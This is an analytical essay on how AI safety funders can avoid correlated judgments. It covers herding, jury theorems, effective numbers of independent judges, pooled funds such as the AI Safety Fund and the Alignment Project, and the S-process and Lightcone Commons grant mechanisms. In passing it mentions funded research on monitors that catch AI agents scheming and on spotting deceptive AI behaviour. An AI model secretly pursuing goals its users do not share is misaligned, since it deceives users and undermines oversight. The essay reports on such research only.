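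Reputation probably matters more in AI safety than in the model, where the donor eventually finds out who was right. It can take years to learn whether safety research was useful, and sometimes nobody ever does. A donor who cannot check results may judge an officer by whether respected colleagues made the same choice. Devenow and Welch (1996) describe managers who "hide in the herd" so that nobody can assess them individually. Donors who pick grants themselves have less reason to hide in this way than salaried staff or paid advisers.

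Rewarding agreement directly has a similar effect. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) repeated the laboratory experiments and added a version that rewarded people for conforming, to imitate settings where people gain by writing reports that match everyone else's. They again saw substantial cascades. A foundation creates much the same incentive when it treats disagreement with other funders as a warning sign about its own staff.

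### Relying on one source

Secret ballots prevent copying, but they don't make votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and methods. For example, if a witness lies convincingly, every juror is likely to believe the lie.

Suppose eleven funders read the same investigator's report on a project. The report reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time, and each funder, reading it separately, misreads that conclusion 10% of the time. Each funder is therefore right 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). If the eleven vote, their misreadings mostly cancel out and the majority is right 80% of the time. A thousand funders would do no better, because voting cannot correct errors in the report. If eleven funders had each reached 74%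 through separate research, their majority vote would be right 96% of the time.

*A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) makes the same point about courts and many expert panels. A larger jury is better at working out what the evidence suggests, but no better at telling when the evidence is misleading.

A shared report can still be much better than no report. If the eleven funders knew so little about the field that each was right only 55% of the time without it, a majority vote of their independent judgments would be right only 63% of the time. New donors with no background in AI safety may be in roughly this position, so they gain from relying on one good report. They would gain more if they also had a second report by someone who had not read the first.

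### Counting one report three times

People who don't know that several opinions share a source may count that source more than once. Suppose a donor hears that an adviser, a foundation and a well-known researcher all recommend the same project. If each endorsement is independent and right 70% of the time, each multiplies the odds that the project is good by 7/3. Together, the three turn even odds into almost 13 to 1, a 93% chance. But if all three repeat one report that is right 70% of the time, the chance is only 70%.

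More often, opinions overlap only in part. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies how a decision maker should combine the views of experts who share some of their information. Suppose two funders read the same report and then each interview a different former colleague of the applicant. Together they have three pieces of evidence, but a donor who treats their views as independent will count four. If each piece is right 70% of the time and all are positive, the donor will think the project is 97% likely to be good when the true figure is 93%.

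Double counting is easy to miss because everyone in the chain may be honest. An adviser reads a report and recommends the project, a foundation funds it partly because of the adviser, and the applicant lists both as supporters. The simplest defence is to ask each supporter what they relied on. Support from three people is much stronger evidence if they relied on different work rather than on one another.

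### How much independent evidence a group has

A short formula shows how much a group loses when its members' errors are correlated. If n funders assess a project and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them, then

effective number of independent judgments = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

An r of 0 means that one funder's error doesn't help predict another's, and an r of 1 means that all the funders make the same errors. The formula comes from the variance of the group's average estimate, which measures how widely that average misses. Independent errors partly cancel, so the variance of the average is 1/n of a single funder's. If the errors are correlated, it falls only to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of a single funder's. The effective number is the number of independent funders whose average would have the same variance.

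With ten funders and r = 0.1, the effective number of funders is 10/1.9, or about 5.3. With r = 0.5, it is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Each additional funder raises the effective number by less than the one before, and it can never exceed 1/r.

| Funders | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

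Three independent funders together have more information than fifty funders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed more generally in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

The formula holds exactly if all the funders are equally accurate, every pair has the same correlation, and the group takes a simple average. It doesn't account for any bias that is the same for every project. If all ten funders overrate every project by the same amount, r can be zero while the average is still too high.

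Grant decisions are often votes. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) shows that if voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a study of teams of AI models, extends this to correlated votes by replacing the number of voters with the effective number. By that approximation, ten voters who are each right 70% of the time reach the right majority about 92% of the time if they are independent, 84% if r = 0.1 and 72% if r = 0.5.

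A majority vote can be less accurate than the approximation suggests if everyone follows one leader. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates an opinion leader's influence into a correlation between votes. If the leader and followers are all equally accurate, and each follower copies the leader half the time, the errors of any two followers have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. By the formula, even a very large group is then equivalent to at most four independent judgments. But the group's majority vote is no more accurate than the leader alone. When the leader is wrong, followers who are right 70% of the time on their own vote correctly only 35% of the time, so the majority is wrong too. At that accuracy, the leader decides every vote in a large group once followers copy more than about 29% of the time.

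Funders rarely have the data to calculate r, because they seldom find out which grants were mistakes. Researchers who use AI models to grade answers can calculate it, because they can test the models on questions with known answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences were logically related, such as whether one followed from the other. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single model, while nine independent judges would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 questions out of 1,000, which would be expected to happen less than once if they had judged independently.

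*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten models on a different test, which still made them equivalent to only 3.5 independent models. Using models from different developers or changing the instructions did not remove the shared errors. These correlations can't be carried over to human grantmakers, but they show that judges produced by separate organisations can make many of the same mistakes without seeing one another's answers.

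Even a moderate correlation greatly raises the chance that everyone is wrong at once. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated fourteen advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If they were independent, all fourteen would be wrong on about one question in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.2 (measured slightly differently from r), this rose to about one in 2,000, and with 0.5 to about one in 67.

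### Agreement can also mean that the project is good

Ten funders may back the same project because they have all noticed that it is good, so agreement alone does not prove herding. Suppose half of all projects are good, and two funders judge them independently. If each is right 70% of the time, they reach the same verdict on 58% of projects. If each is right 90% of the time, they agree on 82%, and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.64 even though their errors are uncorrelated. Better funders agree more often, so a group of experts with very similar grants may be working as it should.

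Funders can make the same mistake even when their grants never overlap. One may back only technical research and another only policy work, but both may overrate applicants who write well or come from familiar institutions.

Agreement is therefore evidence that a project is good, but usually weaker evidence than it looks. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 72% overall. Nine independent judges of the same ability who agreed unanimously would have been right 99.99% of the time.

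The important question is whether funders' errors are correlated, regardless of how similar their grants are. Errors are correlated if, when one funder overrates a project that later fails, the others tend to overrate it too. Checking this requires an outside measure of how projects turned out and a record of what each funder thought before it heard from the others.

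## Pooled funds: many donors, one grant decision

In a pooled fund, donors cannot copy one another's grant decisions because the fund makes one decision for all of them. Donors also do not have to guess what the others will do, and applicants fill in only one form. But any mistake the fund makes affects all the donors' money.

### How a pooled fund reaches a decision

Suppose eight donors each put $1.5 million into a fund for AI safety research. An administrator holds the money and signs the contracts. Someone writes a call for proposals that sets the topics, the maximum grant size and who may apply. Staff reject applications that don't fit the call, reviewers assess the rest, and a manager or a board picks the winners. Others, such as the administrator's lawyers or a donor who fears embarrassment, may be able to block a grant. Months later the donors get a list of grantees, perhaps with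 a report on what the work achieved.

Donors can keep some influence at any of these stages by sitting on the board, nominating reviewers, or holding back part of their money to spend as they like. The call for proposals is easy to overlook, but it can exclude more research than the reviewers reject. If it covers only studies of AI models that are already on sale, even good reviewers can't consider work on experimental models.

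### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry body to work on the safety of the most advanced AI models. That October, the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* introduced a pooled fund of more than $10 million. The four companies paid into it, as did the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt. The Forum later listed Schmidt Sciences in place of Eric Schmidt.

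The fund's main purpose was to develop better ways of testing models for dangerous abilities. Earlier that year, the companies had promised the White House to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their AI systems, and the Forum presented the fund as part of keeping that promise.

The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit consultancy that had worked on problems from climate to public health, ran the fund. An advisory committee of independent experts, AI company experts and people with grantmaking experience supported it, so the companies had input from the start.

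For the first round, in April 2024, Meridian approached researchers itself instead of holding an open call (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*). The round gave $4 million to 12 recipients (Frontier Model Forum, *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, 2025). They worked on tests of whether AI could help people cause biological harm, methods for dealing with other dangerous abilities, and ways to spot deceptive AI behaviour.

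The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes two of the results. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, wrote 322 questions, many with original photographs, to test how well a model can help someone fix practical problems in virus research. Nemesys Insights, a research company, produced about 1,000 prompts to test whether models help with bacterial weapons.

Meridian opened the second round to other applicants in late 2024, inviting proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic media and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Projects could last up to a year. Meridian expected to pay between $350,000 and $600,000 for each biosecurity or cybersecurity project, and up to $500,000 for each of the others. Its evaluators judged proposals on eight criteria, including the project's likely impact, the team's qualifications and how openly the team would share its results.

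The last deadline passed at the end of January 2025. On 12 May, the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was closing because it had run out of money. It had too little new work coming in, and US nonprofits were finding it harder to raise funds. The Forum, which dates the announcement to June, took over the fund and has managed it directly since.

In November 2025, the Frontier Model Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. It had received over 100 proposals, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research got money to build monitors that catch AI agents scheming, or secretly pursuing goals their users don't share. The California Institute of Technology is working on detecting proteins designed to imitate dangerous ones. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights each received a second grant.

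Applicants waited about ten months for an answer, and Meridian collapsed partway through. If the eight donors had each run their own programme, one administrator's collapse would have disrupted only one programme.

The Forum now puts the fund's total at $12 million. The two rounds used about $9.2 million, which leaves about $2.8 million before running costs. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the rest will go to narrow research projects on "urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security.

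### What the change of administrator did to the fund's independence

Many of the AI Safety Fund's grantees study models made by the companies that pay for it. In the fund's request for cybersecurity proposals, *RFP* (2024), Meridian described the fund as "independent of its funders" and promised that critical views of those funders would not rule out a proposal.

Member companies pay for the Frontier Model Forum through fees, and their representatives make up its board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. The annual report lists six board members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta are not among the fund's listed donors, but they help oversee the Forum, which manages the fund. None of the four philanthropic partners has a board seat.

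A company could influence a fund's grants without vetoing any. If a manager is choosing between two equally good proposals, and one might show that a board member's product is unsafe, the manager may pick the other to avoid an awkward meeting. Researchers who expect this may leave their most critical ideas out of their applications, so the fund never considers them.

No published evidence shows that a company has blocked or steered a grant. The second round funded several projects, including Apollo's, that could embarrass the companies. But Meridian had set that round's topics and criteria, and the applications had been submitted, before the Forum took over. The remaining $2.8 million will be a better test, because the Forum will decide which bottlenecks are urgent.

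When the AI Safety Fund announced the transfer, it presented the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage. That connection could well help the fund choose topics, since company staff know which tests they would use, but it is a drawback when the fund has to decide whether to support a study that criticizes those companies.

The fund was never fully independent, though. Even under Meridian, it paid only for research on models that companies had already released, not on those they were still developing or using internally, which may be more capable.

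More company representatives would not fix the problem, because a shared interest in avoiding bad publicity pushes them all the same way.

The Forum already has a model for a better arrangement. It joined Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, in funding a laboratory study of whether AI helps novices carry out biological procedures. The Forum arranged for an independent board of biosafety and national security experts to review the results before publication. A similar board could choose the AI Safety Fund's grants while the Forum handles the contracts.

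Donors to a pooled fund should also agree in advance on what happens if its administrator closes or its purpose changes. When the Long-Term Future Fund shut down, its organisers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects meant to benefit the long-run future. They gave about $0.9 million to a new AI safety fund at the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Their reason was that many other funders now support the work the old fund paid for. That may be a good use of the money, but people who gave to one fund ended up supporting another with different managers. A written agreement can give donors a vote on the successor or let them take back the remaining money.

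### How much the partners still decide for themselves

Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Packard, launched Humanity AI in October 2025. It covers AI's effects on democracy, education, work, the arts and security, so its scope is much wider than AI safety. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a budget of $500 million over five years.

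That figure can give the wrong idea of how much money the foundations have pooled. Omidyar Network, another of the ten, said that the partners make "aligned" grants from their own portfolios. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that manages giving for other donors, runs a separate pooled fund. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reported the first pooled grants in May. They came to more than $18 million, which is less than 4% of the $500 million. Twelve organisations received $8 million, and the other $10 million was for an open call that had not yet started. The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* announced more in aligned grants from that foundation alone than the 12 organisations received from the pool.

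The partners therefore make their own decisions on everything outside the pool, and any of them can support a project that the pool turns down. But they still face the problems that pooling is meant to solve. For example, two foundations may each assume that the other is funding an organisation, unless they share their plans. The $500 million may also include grants that the foundations would have made anyway.

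The pool's managers can apply one preference to all the money it holds. Its open call will give priority to organisations led by the communities that AI affects most, according to the Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?*. A foundation that disagrees can fund other groups with its own money.

The Alignment Project leaves its partners less to decide. Britain's AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems do what people intend. It started with just over £15 million, and its early partners included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and public research bodies in Britain and Canada. OpenAI, Microsoft and others later joined, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of that, about a fifth.

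The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came in from 42 countries. The Institute assessed all of them and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects received funding.

The Institute has not published whether the partners have any say in individual awards. It says its own team runs the process with outside reviewers. The partners presumably gave up most of their control over the money they paid in, though each can still make other grants. Since a government body runs the process, the companies don't oversee the administrator as they do at the Forum. They could still influence it by threatening to leave, and losing OpenAI would cost the project a fifth of its budget.

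Coefficient Giving now invites other donors to pay into the funds it makes grants from. Each fund covers one cause, so donors choose which cause to support and Coefficient's staff choose the grants. Donors who want to pick individual grants can ask Coefficient for advice instead.

Most of Coefficient's money still comes from Tuna and Moskovitz, so a new donor should ask whether the couple will give less in response. Even if they don't, the gift adds money without adding another grantmaker's judgment. If new donors gave another $500 million through Coefficient in 2026, its expected share of the field's grants would rise from 56% to about 66%. If they gave the same sum through other grantmakers, Coefficient's share would fall to about 44%.

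| Fund | Who pays in | Who runs the selection | What partners keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Four AI companies and four philanthropic partners | The Forum, previously Meridian | Only money outside the fund |
| Humanity AI | Ten foundations | Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages the pool | Their aligned grants, which can be far larger than the pool |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and philanthropic funders | The AI Security Institute, with outside reviewers | Only money outside the project |
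| Coefficient's funds | Tuna, Moskovitz and other donors | Coefficient's staff | The choice of cause, and money outside the funds |

### What pooling saves and what it loses

Pooling saves the most work when the donors would otherwise attract the same applicants. If the AI Safety Fund's eight donors had each held their own call, and the same 100 teams had applied to all of them, the teams would have written 800 applications and the donors would have read 800. With one fund, the teams write 100. Even if five reviewers read each one, that makes 500 readings instead of 800.

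A pool also stops its members from waiting for one another to give. Alice and Bob, the two donors who each hoped the other would pay for their favourite charity, can't hold out this way once both have put their money into the same fund. But they can still wait before joining, and donors outside the pool can still hold back in the hope that the pool will pay.

A pool's blind spots affect all of its money. Suppose each grantmaker has a 20% chance of unfairly dismissing some new line of research. If eight donors decide separately, and their blind spots are unrelated, the chance that all eight dismiss it is about one in 400,000. If they pool all their money and make one decision, the chance is 20%. Two separate pools would lower it to 4%, and three to 0.8%. A few pools can therefore provide most of the protection of eight separate funders with much less paperwork.

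Pooled funds can share donors and still make separate decisions. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences have paid into both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, but a researcher rejected by one fund can still apply to the other, where different people will read the proposal. The number of decision-making bodies matters more than the number of donors, as long as the donors don't steer both bodies towards the same choices.

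Pooled grants can also mislead other funders. A project funded by the AI Safety Fund can truthfully name eight well-known backers, and other funders may mistake these for eight separate endorsements when they reflect a single grant decision.

In its calls, Meridian asked applicants whether it could show their materials to other funders, and said it might pass on "particularly strong applications". This gives good projects that Meridian rejects a second chance at funding without another application. But the other funders also learn that Meridian liked those projects, and never see the ones it may have underrated. A fund could instead share every rejected proposal whose author agrees, without saying which ones it preferred. After the second round, that would have given other funders about 90 proposals to judge for themselves.

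### Whether a diverse panel restores independence

Supporters of pooling can answer that a fund can recruit people with different views, such as an economist, a computer scientist, a former official and two critics of the AI companies, and let them decide together. Such a panel should make fewer shared mistakes than five people with the same training. If the average correlation between reviewers' errors falls from 0.5 to 0.1, five reviewers are worth 3.6 independent judgments instead of 1.7.

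Whether the fund benefits depends on how the panel reaches its decision. A panel might have five reviewers who each approve 70% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, like the five funders in the earlier example. In some panels the reviewers judge separately, while in others one speaks first and the rest may adopt that view before voting.

| How the panel decides | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded |
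|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, one approval is enough | 99.8% | 83% |
| Separate scores, majority vote | 84% | 16% |
| Majority vote, others copy the first speaker half the time | 73% | 27% |
| Majority vote, others always copy the first speaker | 70% | 30% |
| Separate scores, all five must agree | 17% | 0.2% |

If reviewers copy the first speaker half the time, the panel loses most of the benefit of having five reviewers. It can still look as diverse as before, and its members may feel they had a proper discussion.

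Reviewers should still talk to each other, because one may know that an experiment has already failed, or may have misread the budget. If everyone writes down a score and their reasons first, the discussion can correct such mistakes without hiding what each person originally thought. Anyone who then changes a score can explain which new fact changed their mind.

Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem, because the more independent the reviewers are, the less often they all say yes. Under this rule, five reviewers who always think alike fund 70% of good projects, while five independent ones fund 17%. A fund that recruits a diverse panel and then requires consensus will turn down most of the good projects that a uniform panel would accept.

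A consensus rule also gives reviewers a reason to copy one another. If each of the other four reviewers adopts the first speaker's view half the time, the rule funds 37% of good projects instead of 17%. Reviewers who want to make any grants will learn to defer to one another. At one time, any manager of the Long-Term Future Fund could veto a grant, which amounts to a consensus rule unless managers save their vetoes for serious objections.

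A pooled fund can allow vetoes on projects that could do great harm and let a single reviewer approve any other project. If five reviewers score projects separately and any one of them can approve a grant, the pool funds the same projects as five separate funders of equal ability would, provided it has enough money. Joint grant rounds such as the S-process use software to turn each evaluator's separate estimates into grants without a vote.

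A panel can't fund a good project that was rejected before reaching it. The Alignment Project rejected about 700 applications before the expert reviewers and moderation board assessed full proposals, and only 41 afterwards. Suppose one person reads each application in the first round and passes 70% of the good ones. A panel of five, each also with a 70% chance of approving a good project, then votes independently on the applications that passed, and the majority decides. The panel alone would fund 84% of good projects, but the two stages together fund only 59%. Having a second person read a random sample of the early rejections would show how many good projects the first reader misses.

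Neither the Forum nor the Institute has disclosed whether its reviewers score proposals before they confer, or how it combines their scores. Donors could ask for both disclosures as a condition of paying in. They could also ask the fund to keep reviewers' first scores, including those for rejected projects, so that someone can later compare them with how the projects turned out.

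## Joint grant rounds that keep evaluators' judgments separate

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant method, the *S-process*, requires several evaluators to score projects separately. They estimate how much good each project would do with different amounts of money, and software turns those estimates into grants. The evaluators discuss the projects but never vote on them, so an evaluator who likes a project does not have to persuade the others.

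### How the S-process works

Applicants fill in a form, and most also need a small advance, called a speculation grant, to be considered on equal terms. The 2026 round had about 200 applications, up from about 120 the year before.

A round usually has six to twelve evaluators, three to six of whom have done the job before. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists twelve, in tracks called Main, Fairness and Freedom. The fund calls its evaluators "recommenders" because the funder makes the final decision.

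The evaluators skim all the applications, rate their interest in each from 0 to 4, and claim some for closer study. For each project they assess, they draw a *marginal value function*, a curve showing how much good they think each additional dollar would do. The curve usually slopes down, because the first $100,000 might pay for a researcher the project can't start without, while the tenth $100,000 might only pay for a nicer office. It reaches zero where the evaluator thinks more money would do no good.

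Evaluators also write notes, read one another's, and ask questions in meetings. They can then redraw their curves.

The funder, usually Tallinn, draws a curve for each evaluator. Each curve shows how much he values letting that evaluator direct the first dollar, the millionth dollar and so on. If an evaluator has two brilliant suggestions and a long list of mediocre ones, the curve should start high and drop quickly.

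The software then allocates the money in small amounts. It assigns each amount to the evaluator whose curve is highest at that point, then gives it to the project that evaluator values most, given what the project has already received. The Survival and Flourishing Fund therefore describes its final figures as the result of numbers from both funders and evaluators. The funder can adjust the result before accepting it. Evaluators learn only at the end how much money they have directed.

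### Two evaluators and three projects

Suppose two evaluators, Priya and Tom, consider monitoring software, a training course and a survey. The table shows how much good each evaluator thinks a dollar would do in the first, second and third $100,000 given to each project.

| Project | Priya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software | 10, 8, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Training course | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 8, 2 |
| Survey | 7, 6, 3 | 7, 6, 3 |

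The funder has $400,000 and trusts Priya and Tom equally, so they take turns directing $100,000 at a time. Priya gives her first $100,000 to the software (10) and Tom gives his to the course (9). Each would then rather give a second $100,000 to the same project (8) than fund the survey (7). The software and the course get $200,000 each, and the survey, the only project they both like, gets nothing.

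A committee that averaged the two evaluators' scores would instead give the survey $200,000 and the software and the course $100,000 each. The survey's first two instalments average 7 and 6, the software's first averages 5, and the course's first averages 4.5. If both evaluators had to approve every grant, only the survey would get any money.

If the funder had $600,000 instead, Priya and Tom would each have $100,000 left after funding their favourites, and both would give it to the survey. The funder can also divide the money according to his view of the evaluators. If he had $400,000 and let Priya direct $300,000 of it, the software would get $200,000 and the other two projects $100,000 each.

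### Why one keen evaluator can be enough

The committee's grants are better by the evaluators' average scores, which add up to 22.5, compared with 17.5 for the S-process. If Priya and Tom have both studied all three projects and mean the same thing by a 7, the committee is right and the S-process fails to use some of what they know.

But a zero often means only that the evaluator never looked at the proposal. In 2026 the fund asked each evaluator to form opinions on 50 of about 200 proposals. If they chose at random, any two would have assessed only about 12 of the same proposals. A committee that counted missing opinions as zeros would favour the projects everybody already knew.

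A funder can also learn more from an evaluator's enthusiasm than from approval. Suppose half of all projects are good, and each evaluator is keen on 20% of the good ones but only 2% of the bad ones. A project that one evaluator is keen on has a 91% chance of being good. If four others have studied it separately and none of them is keen, the chance falls only to 82%, because evaluators usually aren't keen even on good projects. In the earlier example, where five funders said yes or no, a project with one yes and four noes had a 7% chance of being good.

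These invented numbers make the evaluators look too good. If only a fifth of applicants are good, the 82% falls to 53%. And if one evaluator is easy to charm, applicants need to charm only that one. The S-process, like any rule under which one backer is enough, gives little protection against a project that could do serious harm. That is why the company that runs the fund's rounds keeps the right to refuse a grant.

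Evaluators can sometimes gain by hiding what they like. Suppose that in the $600,000 round Priya also likes a podcast and scores its first $100,000 at 6.5. If she is honest, she and Tom each put $100,000 into the survey. If she pretends to dislike the survey, Tom still pays for its first $100,000 and she can fund the podcast. The grants are then worth 31.5 instead of 31 by her scores, but 24 instead of 30 by Tom's. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and has been an evaluator in four of the fund's rounds, thinks people can game the system a little, but not without others noticing.

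### What went wrong in 2026

Zach Stein-Perlman, the 2026 evaluator who wrote *SFF is very suboptimal*, liked the idea of the S-process but thought the fund ran it badly. He guessed that its grants did more than half as much good as a better system could have done with the same money.

His main complaint was that the work took well over the 30 hours the fund had told evaluators to expect. One task was to rate every application within an hour by looking at the top of each, which would have allowed about 20 seconds per application. The software was full of bugs and sometimes deleted his notes. Applicants also waited five months from the deadline for a decision, and the fund holds only one round a year.

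Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the rounds, accepted some of this and corrected other parts. It found in its edit log that the software had reverted one of his notes and cut three others short. Another bug had affected three proposals and stopped evaluators from finishing the rating task. The company fixed it within a day of hearing about it. The company also pointed out that evaluators did divide the proposals among themselves, and that speculation grants had already moved more than $8 million in April and May.

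The most important criticism of the method itself is that some evaluators' curves did not match their opinions. In one evaluator's curves, funding beyond $1.7 million had no value for any applicant. After Stein-Perlman objected, that evaluator raised the limit for some applicants. An evaluator who thought he probably meant them commented that the figure had made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of his account.

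A mistake like this can misdirect a lot of money. Suppose an evaluator directs $1.7 million and thinks the first dollar to a lab does twice as much good as the first dollar to a think tank. If both curves fall in a straight line to zero at $1.7 million, the software gives the lab about $1.13 million and the think tank about $570,000. If the lab's curve should have reached zero at $5.1 million, the lab should have received all of the money, so the evaluator misdirected about a third of it despite being right about which project is better.

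Evaluators can also make the same mistake without copying one another. Applicants could ask for a matching pledge, money that the fund promises to add to other donors' gifts. Stein-Perlman suspected that several evaluators left the settings for these pledges at their defaults, which may have pushed all their estimates in the same direction. Many evaluators also read AI summaries instead of the long applications. If a summary leaves out a team's best result, everyone who relies on it will underrate the team.

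Mowshowitz thought the specific criticisms were valid but still viewed the fund favourably. He has often spent more than the official 30 hours on a round, sometimes several times that, and could not keep 200 applications in his head.

### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026, Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons to open a version of the S-process to many funders. He heads Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that runs the online forum LessWrong and had helped build the Survival and Flourishing Fund's software. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) invited anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year to join.

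Each evaluator writes a *funding order* instead of drawing curves. An order might fund project Alpha until another dollar there would do no more good than a dollar to project Beta, then fund both until a third project is just as good, and so on. The order has to cover much more money than the evaluator expects to direct, because nobody knows the actual amount in advance.

Funders write orders too, but they can list evaluators as well as projects. A funder might let one evaluator direct the first $500,000 and then split the rest between that evaluator and another. Funders can also choose every project themselves or bring in their own evaluator. Habryka expects a funder with a trusted evaluator to need two or three hours. He suggests about 10 hours for a funder who must choose among unfamiliar evaluators, and 50 for one who wants to pick the projects.

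Lightcone Commons tries to fix several problems evaluators complained about. Evaluators don't have to attend meetings or look at every application, and they can stick to subjects they know. The application has only four required sections. The software gives matching pledges no special treatment. Habryka also wants evaluators to stay on from one round to the next, so they can update an existing ordering instead of starting again. He estimates that a new evaluator needs at least 40 to 50 hours at first, and another 20 to 30 each round.

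Habryka plans a round every three months. One commenter calculated that some applicants could still wait five months. Habryka replied that the average wait should be closer to two months, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in 2027.

Nobody can veto another funder's grant. Habryka's staff can refuse to handle a payment, but the funder can still send the money directly. The lack of a veto protects unusual projects but does nothing about the unilateralist's curse. Nobody checks that all the grants make sense together, either. Lightcone Commons' *Apply* warns organisations not to submit two projects that couldn't both go ahead, because different funders might each pay for one.

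Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, and the platform charges another 3%. A $100,000 grant made on an evaluator's advice therefore costs the funder $105,000, although large funders pay lower rates. On a $20 million round, the standard fees would come to $400,000 for evaluators and $600,000 for the platform.

### How funders split a bill

When two funders want to support the same project, they divide the cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round. Suppose funder A has $3 million and wants to give a project up to $100,000, while funder B has $1 million and wants to give it up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, so A pays $75,000 and B pays $25,000. A then stops, and B pays the remaining $50,000 alone, which brings its total to $75,000 as well.

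Both funders do better than they would have separately. A was ready to spend $100,000 and B $150,000, but each pays $75,000. That leaves A with $25,000 and B with $75,000 for the next project in its ranking. For the part they both wanted to fund, each pays 2.5% of its budget.

For Alice and Bob, the rule gives the even split that GiveWell recommended. Neither has to guess what the other will do, because the software recalculates the split whenever someone changes an order or a budget.

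But a funder can get out of paying by hiding its interest. If A leaves the project off its list, B will pay the whole $150,000. A can also bring less money to the round. If it brought $1 million instead of $3 million, it would pay only $50,000 towards the project and could spend the other $2 million elsewhere. Lightcone Commons concedes that the algorithm isn't perfect but calls it "good enough".

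Funders promise nothing when they join. They can first read all the applications and nearly all the evaluations, and simulate where their money would go. At the end, every funder locks in a budget and an order. If one changes anything, the others can respond, and the round closes only when all approve. If they keep responding to each other's changes without reaching agreement, Habryka will look for a compromise or, as a last resort, remove a funder. Once the round closes, funders have two months to send the money. Anyone who fails to pay can never take part again.

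This is a much stronger promise than a pledge to give "if others do", but it comes late. Until then, a funder can leave if it doesn't like how the costs are being split.

### The first round

Habryka expected the first round to give away between $15 million and $25 million. The funders' tentative plans in July came to about $24 million:

- Tallinn offered $10 million, on condition that others put in as much.
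- Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, and $10 million over the first year if the round went well.
- Two anonymous donors planned at least $3 million and $2 million.
- The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed a month later, and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund planned about $2 million each.
- Two individuals, Timothy Telleen-Lawton and Andreas Stuhlmüller, planned about $300,000 between them.

The other funders' plans totaled roughly $14 million, enough to meet Tallinn's condition. Moskovitz's contribution could also make evaluations more independent, because most of his giving goes through Coefficient's staff, while here other people can assess projects that Coefficient has overlooked or rejected.

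By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants and published a report on them. The amounts above are from the July plans, and the final contributions may differ. How much each evaluator directed matters more for independence than the total, since a round with eight funders can still depend on one person's judgment.

### Where independence can leak

Lightcone Commons' staff give each application several ratings of one to five stars before evaluators open it. The ratings save time, but every evaluator sees them before forming an opinion. If the staff underrate an unfamiliar kind of research, few evaluators may read those applications closely, even if none of them copy each other. A commenter on the launch post asked whether the ratings would reflect the staff's own views of a project's impact, or only how complete and clear the application was.

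Habryka has a lot of influence over the round. He leads the organisation whose staff give the ratings, selects all the evaluators except those funders bring in, and is an evaluator himself. This doesn't necessarily bias the results, and the evaluators he wanted to recruit included people from Google DeepMind and journalism. But if he tends to choose people who think as he does, their errors will be correlated even if they work carefully.

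By default, all funders and evaluators can also see each evaluator's funding order early. Evaluators don't have to explain their orders, and can restrict who reads their explanations. The platform therefore makes the orders easier to see than the evidence behind them, which is the arrangement most likely to start a cascade. Hiding each order until every evaluator had saved a first version would be safer.

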